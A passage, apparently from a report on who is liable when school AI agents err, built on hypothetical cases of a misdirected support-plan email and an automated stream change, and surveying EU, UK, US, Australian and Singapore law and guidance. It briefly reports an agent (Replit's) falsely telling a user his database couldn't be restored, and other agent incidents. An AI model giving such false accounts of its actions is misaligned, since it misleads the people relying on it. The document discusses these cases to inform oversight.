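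| School | Gave the agent access to support plans and parents' addresses | Could have kept support plans out of the agent's reach | Tells both families and tries to get the plan back | Likeliest to face a claim |
| Supplier | Designed a screen that shortened the name | Could have made the software compare the student number on the plan with the one on the contact record | Hands over its records and fixes the screen | Depends on its contract with the school and on product liability law |
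| Model developer | Trained the model that picked the wrong record | Could make such errors rarer, but never saw this email | Explains the known weaknesses of that version | Hard to reach, except perhaps under product liability law |

All four helped to cause the disclosure, so the first question does little to show who is responsible. The second is more useful, because the supplier could have stopped every email of this kind by comparing student numbers, while the teacher could at best have stopped this one. The school has both families' phone numbers and should call them the same afternoon, before anyone settles who is to blame, because the Browne family may forward the plan that evening. This holds even if the supplier eventually pays.

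### What the Air Canada decision covers

The best-known legal decision on an automated system's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

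Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its chatbot. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's summary of what the argument amounted to. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

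To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A student who enrols because a college's agent promised a refund of fees has much the same case. But Ella's parents did not rely on anything false, and the disclosure itself caused the harm. Moving a student to a lower stream isn't a statement either. Moffatt's claim therefore covers few actions, but the reasoning behind it applies more widely, because an email from a school's own account is at least as much the school's doing as a chatbot's reply is an airline's.

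The decision carries little formal weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It didn't explain to the tribunal why it shouldn't be liable or how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms that it didn't produce. Moffatt used the chatbot before the release of ChatGPT, so the case offers little guidance on a modern agent involving several companies.

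### From false statements to harmful actions

Later rulings and statutes have mostly eliminated the excuse that the AI did it, but they have not settled who pays instead. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question of who is liable to consumers as still "wide open" in June 2026.

That month the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, the court treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements" and rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources. Unlike Moffatt, the publishers complained about what the system told other people, so their case is closer to Ella's. But it still concerned published words, and Schneier's essay leaves open whether the ruling will stand.

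Schneier proposes a broader rule, under which the law would treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. If a school would answer for a secretary who posted Ella's plan to the wrong address, it would also answer for software that emailed the plan to the wrong address. This seems right for deciding what the school owes the family, but it helps less in dividing liability between the school, which switched the agent on, and the supplier, which runs it.

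California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it could cover all four parties in Ella's case. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred them from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A supplier could argue that the teacher's approval caused the disclosure, or that nobody could have foreseen two students with such similar names, though the second argument would be weak because similar names are common in schools.

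Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar argument in September 2026. He compared agents to tools and saw no sense in blaming a tool for doing what someone told it to do. His remarks matter more to suppliers than to state schools, because the commission mainly polices businesses. Criminal law is harder to apply to agents. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports testimony from Paul Ohm, a law professor, that American hacking laws don't extend easily to them. The main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and a teacher whose agent opens the wrong records has no such intention.

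### What could Ella's family claim?

In England, the family's most direct route would probably be a data protection claim against the school, which decides how it uses student data. The Court of Appeal considered a similar mistake, made without AI, in *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025). The administrator of a police pension scheme had posted members' annual benefit statements to out-of-date addresses, and 432 members appealed after the High Court struck out their claims.

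The High Court had seen no evidence that anyone else had opened the pension members' statements. According to Cooley's *English Court of Appeal Rules on Compensation for Data Breaches*, the Court of Appeal decided that the members did not have to prove that anyone had, and that they could recover compensation for fear of what might follow if the fear was objectively well founded. The Supreme Court listed a further appeal for October 2026, so the rule may change. Ella's family would depend on it less than the pension members did, because the Browne family received the plan and could read it. Ella's family would still have to show that the school had broken data protection law and that the disclosure had harmed them.

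The family could also argue that the school or the supplier was negligent. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. Suppose the school had tested the agent thoroughly, the screen had shown full names, and one email in 50,000 still went to the wrong person. A court might find that nobody had been careless, and Ella then couldn't recover her loss through a negligence claim.

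### The EU's new product liability rules

Strict liability avoids that problem by making even a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this principle to software. It covers products that a company first places on the EU market, or puts into service there, after 8 December 2026. (The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date from 9 December.) Agents already on sale by then fall outside it, though lawyers will probably argue about whether a major update makes an old agent a new product.

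Several of its rules cover products that involve more than one company. A business that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and a language model inside an agent would probably count as a component. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies divide the cost.

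The teacher's click would not protect the supplier, because under the directive a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. No contract can exclude that liability either. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant records. If the supplier doesn't disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the supplier can try to rebut this.

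Even so, Ella's family would probably get nothing under the directive, because it compensates only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except property that people use only for professional purposes;
- the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

The disclosure of a support plan isn't on the list, and neither is lost money by itself, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Ella could claim if the disclosure led to a recognised psychological illness, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the software. A student might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a professor who lost lecture notes would not. The directive does not change data protection claims.

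The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, and that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared faulty AI to a phone charger that explodes. That example fits the existing product rules better than the case for new ones, because an explosion injures people and damages property. A student who spends a year in the wrong stream would be a stronger example, because the existing rules do not list that harm.

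### Contracts with suppliers, and contracts an agent makes

The contract between a school and its supplier decides how they share a loss, but Ella's family never signed it. If a court orders the school to compensate her, the contract may make the school bear the loss itself or set a low cap on the supplier's share. Some companies already put the risk on the customer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. A school should look for such terms before it buys. It should also make the supplier promise to announce changes of model, and to keep logs and hand them over quickly, because without them the school may be unable to explain its email.

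An agent can also commit a school to a new contract. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If an agent told to "sort out the coach for the museum trip" booked a non-refundable one, the school couldn't escape the contract merely because nobody had read it. The statute doesn't decide whether the school had authorised its agent to spend the money. The simplest protection is to give the agent no means of payment, or a card with a low limit.

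### The person nearest the button

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system commonly takes the blame for its failure, even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

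Ella's teacher fits the description. The teacher did not choose the agent or the approval screen, but the teacher's name appears beside "approved". After the incidents described earlier, Amazon blamed user error and the Swedish broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor". Both explanations may be true, but they draw attention away from whoever gave the agent so much access.

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) objects to blaming the software by describing agents as employees who ignored company policy. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

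The main reply to Elish is that a named person has to be answerable, or nobody is. Baker Botts traces the idea to a 1979 remark from IBM that a computer can't be held accountable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* uses a definition of accountability that requires someone to answer to a body that can question them, judge them and require a correction. Software can't answer in this way, and a parent who writes to "the AI team" may go from one office to another without reaching anyone who can.

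A school can accept both arguments, because the person who answers for the agent doesn't have to be the person who clicked. Before it switches the agent on, the school should name an owner who can change its permissions, suspend it and spend money on repairs. A deputy head could do this, but a classroom teacher usually couldn't. The teacher would still answer for missing something the screen showed. If it had shown "Parents of Ella Browne" in full, approving the email would have been at least partly the teacher's mistake. To judge a doubtful case, the school could show the same screen to several colleagues, without warning them and with the usual amount of time to decide. If most of them also approve the email, the school should change the screen before it disciplines the teacher.

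### What an action log should contain

An owner can't explain an action without a record of it. The table shows what a useful entry for Ella's case might contain.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | MSG-1184 | That the school, the supplier and the parents are discussing the same email |
| Person instructing | The teacher's name, the exact request and the time | Whether the teacher asked for the right student |
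| Model version | The exact version of the model and of the supplier's software | Whether other schools might have the same fault |
| Information read | Support plan of student 2041, contact record of student 2014 | That the agent mixed up two students |
| Approver | The teacher's name, the time and a copy of the approval screen | Whether the teacher could have seen the error |
| Effect | One email with one attachment, and the address it went to | Whom the school has to contact |
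| Later correction | Calls to both families, the Brownes' reply and a new check on student numbers | Whether anyone repaired the harm and its cause |

Schools can easily forget to keep a copy of the approval screen. Without it, the entry shows that the teacher approved an email to the Brownes, but not that the screen hid their name. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends recording the agent's permissions and the policy that applied, which would show whether the school had meant to let the agent send support plans at all.

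The software that carries out the action should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The log should cite the support plan by document number and version, because copying the plan would create another place from which Ella's diagnosis could leak. Most staff don't need to see the full entry.

Suppliers seem more used to recording actions than to correcting them. For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, guides and other documents about agents. They found clear descriptions of monitoring or records in 37, of recovery in two, and of a way for people to challenge an action in one, which was a general work on contestable AI rather than a description of an agent. A single researcher did most of the coding, the sample wasn't representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. Still, a detailed log doesn't show a school that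 the supplier also has a complaints procedure.

### What a log cannot prove

Audit trails record only part of what happened, although Ferguson has said, as Zweifel-Keegan reports, that they "tell the real story". The log can show that the teacher approved the email four seconds after the screen opened, but not whether the teacher read the screen or whether a longer look would have helped. If it shows that the email went to the Brownes' address, the school still can't tell from it whether they forwarded the plan before deleting it. The agent may also have acted through a route that the log doesn't cover, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

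The log also can't show why the model chose student 2014. If the school asked the agent, it might reply that it had confused two similar names. That reply is weak evidence because the model writes it after the event, from the conversation and whatever records it can see, and would produce an equally fluent explanation if the real cause were something else. An agent asked whether the names confused it may also simply agree. False reports can sound confident, as when Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database.

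Written reasoning saved before the action is somewhat better evidence, because hindsight can't have influenced it, but it may still leave out what affected the result. A test gives stronger evidence. Suppose the supplier runs the same version of the model on invented students, and the agent picks the wrong family in 30 of 100 trials with similar surnames and in none with different ones. The names are then very probably part of the cause. The test can't prove what happened on that one afternoon, but it identifies a tendency that the supplier can work to fix.

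### How can a parent challenge the action?

Ella's parents have never seen the agent and can't read its log. They may not know that the school sent the email, since it went to somebody else. The school therefore has to act first. It should tell them what it disclosed, to whom and when, and give them the action identifier and the name of the person handling the matter. It should also call the Brownes, ask them to delete the plan and confirm in writing that they have, and tell Ella's parents that it can't verify the deletion.

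Other actions are harder to notice. A parent who asks why a child has started getting easier mathematics may not know that an agent added a tag. The school should treat that question as a challenge to the action and search its logs by the student's name and the rough date. If parents had to supply an identifier or know that AI was involved, most mistakes would never reach anyone who could correct them.

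Once a challenge arrives, the school could handle it as follows:

1. The owner saves the relevant log entries so that the system doesn't delete them on schedule, and pauses similar actions if the fault might recur.
2. Someone other than the approver reviews what happened, using the original records instead of the agent's summary.
3. The reviewer has the authority to reverse the action, or takes it to someone who does.
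4. The school writes to the family in plain language, explaining what went wrong, what it has corrected and what it can't undo.
5. If the family disagrees, the letter tells them where they can take the complaint outside the school.

The family needs only the part of the log that concerns their child. A full copy might expose other students, including Ella Browne, whose contact details are in it. The school should also keep entries long enough for people to discover a mistake. A parent may learn of a wrong email within days, but may learn that their child was placed in the wrong stream only at the end of the year, when a log kept for 30 days would already have expired.

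Fully correcting the record of a student in the wrong stream means changing the tag, teaching the missed algebra and disregarding any test result that the easier work lowered. In Ella's case, the school can add a check on student numbers so that it doesn't repeat the mistake, and offer her support if other students have found out. She and her parents are the best judges of what would help, so the school should ask them before it closes the complaint.

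## What do law and official guidance require?

The email about Ella disclosed information, but some of an agent's actions also decide something about a student, and many legal systems have special rules for such decisions. Suppose a school's agent reviews a year group's mathematics results and proposes moving 100 students to a different stream. Leo, who is 14, would move to a lower stream that prepares students for an easier exam. The screen lists each student's name, current stream and proposed stream. The head of mathematics looks at the list for three minutes, less than two seconds per student, and approves all 100 changes with one click.

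Under several laws, what the school owes Leo depends on whether a teacher made the decision with help from software or the decision was automated, meaning made without meaningful human involvement. The school could argue the first, and Leo's parents the second. What the school must do also depends on whether a rule is binding law, which a court or regulator can enforce, or official guidance, which a school can usually depart from without breaking the law.

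### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

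Leo's move is probably significant enough, because it could limit his exam grades and later his choice of courses. EU data protection authorities give university admission as an example of a significant decision. Placing a pupil in a group to practise fractions for one lesson would not qualify. The GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child. The preamble isn't binding by itself, but it makes the exceptions risky for a school to use.

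The word "solely" is harder to apply. According to the same authorities, token human involvement isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The head of mathematics has the authority and competence, but the screen showed no data. Spending two minutes on each student's record would have taken three hours and 20 minutes. The school would also have a fair argument that the decision wasn't solely automated if the screen had given reasons and the teacher had checked the doubtful cases and rejected some.

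The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar division of work in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank that received the score refused to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the person no explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

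By analogy, the agent's proposal could itself count as the automated decision if teachers nearly always accept it. The analogy isn't exact, because the ruling concerned two companies and a loan contract, while the agent and the teacher both act for one school. But a school whose staff accepted all 100 of the agent's proposals would struggle to show that they had not drawn strongly on those proposals.

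If the move is an automated decision and no exception applies, the school should not have made it this way. If an exception does apply, Leo can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court decided that an organisation must explain intelligibly the procedure it actually used, and that handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. For example, the school could tell Leo that five more marks in the January test would have kept him in his stream. The school should find this out by rerunning the agent on an altered record, not by asking the agent.

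### The AI Act covers streaming even if a teacher decides

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates systems according to their intended purpose, and places the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Four of these are in education:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions and programmes;
- evaluating what students have learned;
- assessing the level of education a person will receive or can enter;
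- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) applies the first category to systems that assign students to courses within a school, and the third to tools that recommend a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. Leo's move would fit either description. The guidelines class a tool that recommends a level as high-risk even though teachers may override it, because it could put students at the wrong level.

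Under this approach, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", whether the head of mathematics spends three minutes or three hours. A supplier can't avoid the classification by adding an approval button, or by dividing the work among one component that reads marks, another that ranks students and a third that changes the record. The Commission would assess the components as a single system, and it mentions agents specifically.

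Minor tasks, such as calculating a student's average grade, are exempt unless the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to predict how a student will do. The exemptions may therefore not cover a safer design, in which the agent only lists students whose streams don't match their scores. The guidelines exempt a similar tool that flags unusual marking by teachers for a person to investigate, but a list that evaluates each student might count as profiling.

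The line between high-risk uses and everyday teaching is also uncertain. The guidelines exclude adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of course material as part of ongoing support, so an agent that gives Leo easier exercises this week would not count as high-risk. If a tag in Canvas keeps him on easier modules all year, the supplier may still call it adaptive learning, but the effect is much closer to that of placing him in a lower-level course.

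The supplier's stated purpose normally determines the classification, which is a problem for general-purpose agents. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service won't help a supplier whose marketing invites high-risk uses. It also points out that an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider. A school that tells an ordinary office agent to sort students into streams could therefore take on a provider's duties, which few schools could meet.

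The guidelines are still only a draft, and even the final version will be the Commission's interpretation, which courts can reject.

### Oversight, logs and explanation

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The school must assign oversight of such a system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The head of mathematics' click doesn't change the system's classification, but a screen that shows no reasons could therefore breach the oversight duty.

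The system must also record events automatically, and the school must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short for decisions about streaming pupils by ability, since parents may not discover a mistake until the end of the year.

The school would have to tell Leo that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about him. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers decisions that a human made with the system's help, so Leo could ask for an explanation even if the teacher's review was careful. A public school would usually also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

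Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses in education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date for Article 86 is less clear because the article is outside the postponed chapter but depends on a classification inside it.

Systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state school's older agent could therefore have two years beyond 2028, when European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as taking full effect. Lawyers will probably disagree about whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change. Until these dates,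 Leo's main protection in the EU is the GDPR.

The 2026 amendments also extend an exceptional permission to organisations that use AI, including schools. These organisations may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Subject to strict safeguards, a school could use this permission to check which capable students its agent leaves out of the upper stream.

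### The United Kingdom allows automated decisions with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, sees this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

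The rules apply if a system makes a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that the ICO proposes a wide meaning of "decision" that includes any "conclusion or outcome". The agent's conclusion that Leo belongs in the lower stream could therefore count as a decision.

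The legislation sets no minimum time for human involvement to count as meaningful, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament used the same wording for the police in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), an amended part of the Data Protection Act. In advice about recruitment, Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The head of mathematics formally meets both conditions. But the involvement must also be active and genuine, and one click for 100 students with no reasons on the screen probably isn't.

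If it isn't, the school may still make the decision, but it must give Leo information about it and let him respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the agent used special category data, which includes health information. If the agent read about a diagnosed condition in Leo's support plan and took it into account, the school would probably need explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

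This gives schools an awkward incentive to insist that their approvals are meaningful, because admitting they are a formality would trigger the special rules and require all four safeguards. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so the ICO has reason to check how a school's approvals work in practice. A cautious school could offer the safeguards either way, which for a stream change would mean little more than a letter to the family and a proper second look at the decision.

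The ICO published its interpretation as a draft for consultation in March 2026, in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. In a separate 2026 report on agents, which looks ahead at the technology and doesn't set formal rules, the ICO says that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. Equality law also applies, whether a person or an agent made the decision. State schools must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions and policies, including a policy of letting an agent propose pupils' streams.

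### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January 2026, is guidance addressed mainly to companies that sell AI to schools and colleges in England. Schools can use it to compare products. Several standards bear on an agent that proposes streams:

- **Purpose.** The supplier should state what the product is for and who it is for, and review this when it adds features. It should support its claims with evidence.
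- **Permissions.** Administrators should be able to give different users different levels of permission.
- **Testing.** The supplier should test with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test each new version or model before release.
- **Risk assessment.** Every product should have one.
- **Complaints.** There should be a formal way to escalate safety problems and resolve them quickly.

These standards are useful. The one on new models matters because a different model could place students differently without any visible change to the product. The one on a product's purpose would also matter to a school whose supplier turns a drafting tool into an agent.

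Most of the document, however, deals with what students see and how a chatbot affects them, including harmful content, emotional dependence, mental health, and students letting the system do their thinking. It recognises administrative products, including those for communicating with parents, but sets no standard for previewing an action, approving it beforehand, or undoing its result. The permission standard covers what each user may do, and doesn't suggest that an agent should have narrower access than the teacher it works for.

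The logging standard also covers only learner-facing products, and it specifies records of prompts and responses. A supplier could meet it without recording that the agent moved Leo to a lower stream, why it did so, or what the approval screen showed. The department does ask for such controls elsewhere. A product should record the reason when a teacher overrides a student's time limit, and it may require a teacher's approval before a student switches to a mode that gives full answers.

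### Australia keeps teachers in control

The Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools, which Australia's education ministers approved in 2023, says that teachers and school leaders should keep control of decisions and remain accountable for those that AI supports. The framework is guidance, and it doesn't define how much attention amounts to control, so a head of mathematics who only clicked to approve an AI's action could claim to have kept control.

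Other parts of the framework help Leo more. Under these, schools should test tools before using them, tell the people affected, and let them question both the output and any decision it informed. Leo could therefore question the move without first proving that the teacher's approval was a formality. But the framework gives him no right he could enforce in court.

Safer Technologies 4 Schools, a programme for schools in Australia and New Zealand, assesses education products against common criteria for security, privacy and online safety, and has added criteria for AI. This saves each school from investigating every supplier itself. A school would still have to test whether a supplier's agent puts students in the right streams, because an assessment of data protection doesn't show that.

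From 10 December 2026, Australia's federal Privacy Act will require organisations it covers to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The rule includes programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision, so it may still apply when a human gives final approval. State schools generally come under state privacy laws instead. Even where the rule applies, students won't learn from the privacy policy why an agent made a particular decision about them.

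### The United States has no single rule

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new version, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law covers education, among other areas (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026).

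The Colorado law applies when technology "materially influences" an important decision, which is a lower threshold than Article 22's. The teacher's click probably wouldn't take Leo's move outside the law, because the agent chose the 100 names and the teacher changed none of them. The law may still not apply, because a change of stream within a school may not be important enough, or the school itself may be exempt.

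EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from an American privacy group, criticises the number of exemptions in the law. Where the law applies, people must receive a disclosure. After an adverse decision, they can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so Leo's family couldn't sue under it.

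California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The head of mathematics did not analyse anything, so the approval would probably fail this test.

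Leo would still be unlikely to benefit. The rules apply to larger for-profit businesses, not public schools. The education decisions they list are admission to programmes, credentials such as diplomas, suspension and expulsion. Moving a student between streams inside a school isn't clearly on that list. A private college that let an agent reject applicants could have to give them notice, an explanation, and a way to opt out or appeal.

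In most other states, the family would depend on older law. FERPA, the student records law, lets parents inspect their child's records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. If the agent moved Leo because someone had entered his mark as 35 instead of 53, his parents could ask the school to correct the mark, but they couldn't use FERPA to overturn the placement itself. Federal civil rights law also forbids discriminatory placement in schools that receive federal money, whether a teacher or an agent proposed it.

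### Singapore's framework for agents

Most of these rules concern decisions or chatbots, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), was written for agents. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organisations in general and has no special rules for schools.

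IMDA tells organisations to assess an agent by what it can access, what it can change and how easily someone can reverse its actions. It recommends human approval before high-stakes decisions and before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also prefers limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt.

The framework gives more specific advice on approving a change like Leo's move than the English standards do. It says a request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require a written reason before the person approves or rejects. Writing one sentence for each of 100 students would take a while, but it would make it much harder to approve the list without reading it. If no authorised person is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

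IMDA also recommends measuring whether approval works. A low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and very short response times may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the system. The head of mathematics rejected none of the 100 changes and spent less than two seconds on each. Both figures would be reasons to look more closely, though neither would prove there was a problem.

One of the framework's company examples is Dayos, which makes business administration software. Dayos scores each type of IT request by how serious an error would be, whether someone can undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.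 This is the company's own account and gives no error rates, but it shows that an organisation can follow the advice. The framework gives the people affected by an agent no legal rights, so Leo couldn't rely on it in a complaint.

### Rules for messages and file changes

The rules on automated decisions don't cover deleting lecture notes, and they usually don't cover sending an essay reminder, because neither action decides anything about a student. Changing one field from "Maths 2" to "Maths 3" is technically a smaller change than deleting a folder, but it carries out a decision about a person.

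In the EU and the UK, the data protection rules on personal data breaches also cover many harmful messages and file changes. A breach includes the accidental disclosure, loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, so it could be an email that wrongly discloses Ella's support plan, a deleted allergy register, or a spreadsheet in which the agent has attached marks to the wrong names. The school must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the school must also tell the people affected. These duties apply even if a teacher approved the action. However, they begin only after a breach, and they don't require an approval step or an undo button.

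The AI Act also normally requires systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI. Suppliers must mark generated text in a form that software can detect, and the 2026 amendments gave suppliers of systems already on sale until 2 December 2026 to comply. A parent reading an email won't necessarily see such a mark. The Commission's draft guidelines put a university chatbot that only answers general questions about admissions outside the high-risk category, even though an applicant could lose a place because of a wrong answer about a deadline.

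The table compares the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Does the teacher's click take Leo's move outside the rule? | What it provides for Leo | Messages and file changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Only if the review was meaningful | A ban on the automated decision unless an exception applies, then human intervention and a chance to contest it | Not covered, but the GDPR's breach rules may apply |
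| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Binding, with most duties from December 2027 | No | Trained oversight, logs, notice and an explanation | Covered if they form part of a high-risk use; separate transparency rules for some messages |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Binding | Only if the review was meaningful | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Not covered, but UK breach rules may apply |
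| England's product safety standards | Guidance, mainly for suppliers | They don't address this | A tested product and a complaints mechanism | No standard on approving or undoing an agent's actions |
| Australian schools framework | Guidance | No, because it covers decisions that AI supports | Human control and a chance to question the decision | No specific rules |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Binding from January 2027 unless delayed | Probably not | If the law covers the school: disclosure, correction and sometimes human review | Not covered unless they carry out a covered decision |
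| California's automated decision rules | Binding on larger businesses, with compliance due by January 2027 | Only if the teacher analysed the output and could change it | Probably nothing, since streaming isn't clearly listed | Not covered unless they carry out a covered decision |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Guidance | No, and the school should check that approval works | No individual rights | Human approval before sending communications or permanently deleting data |
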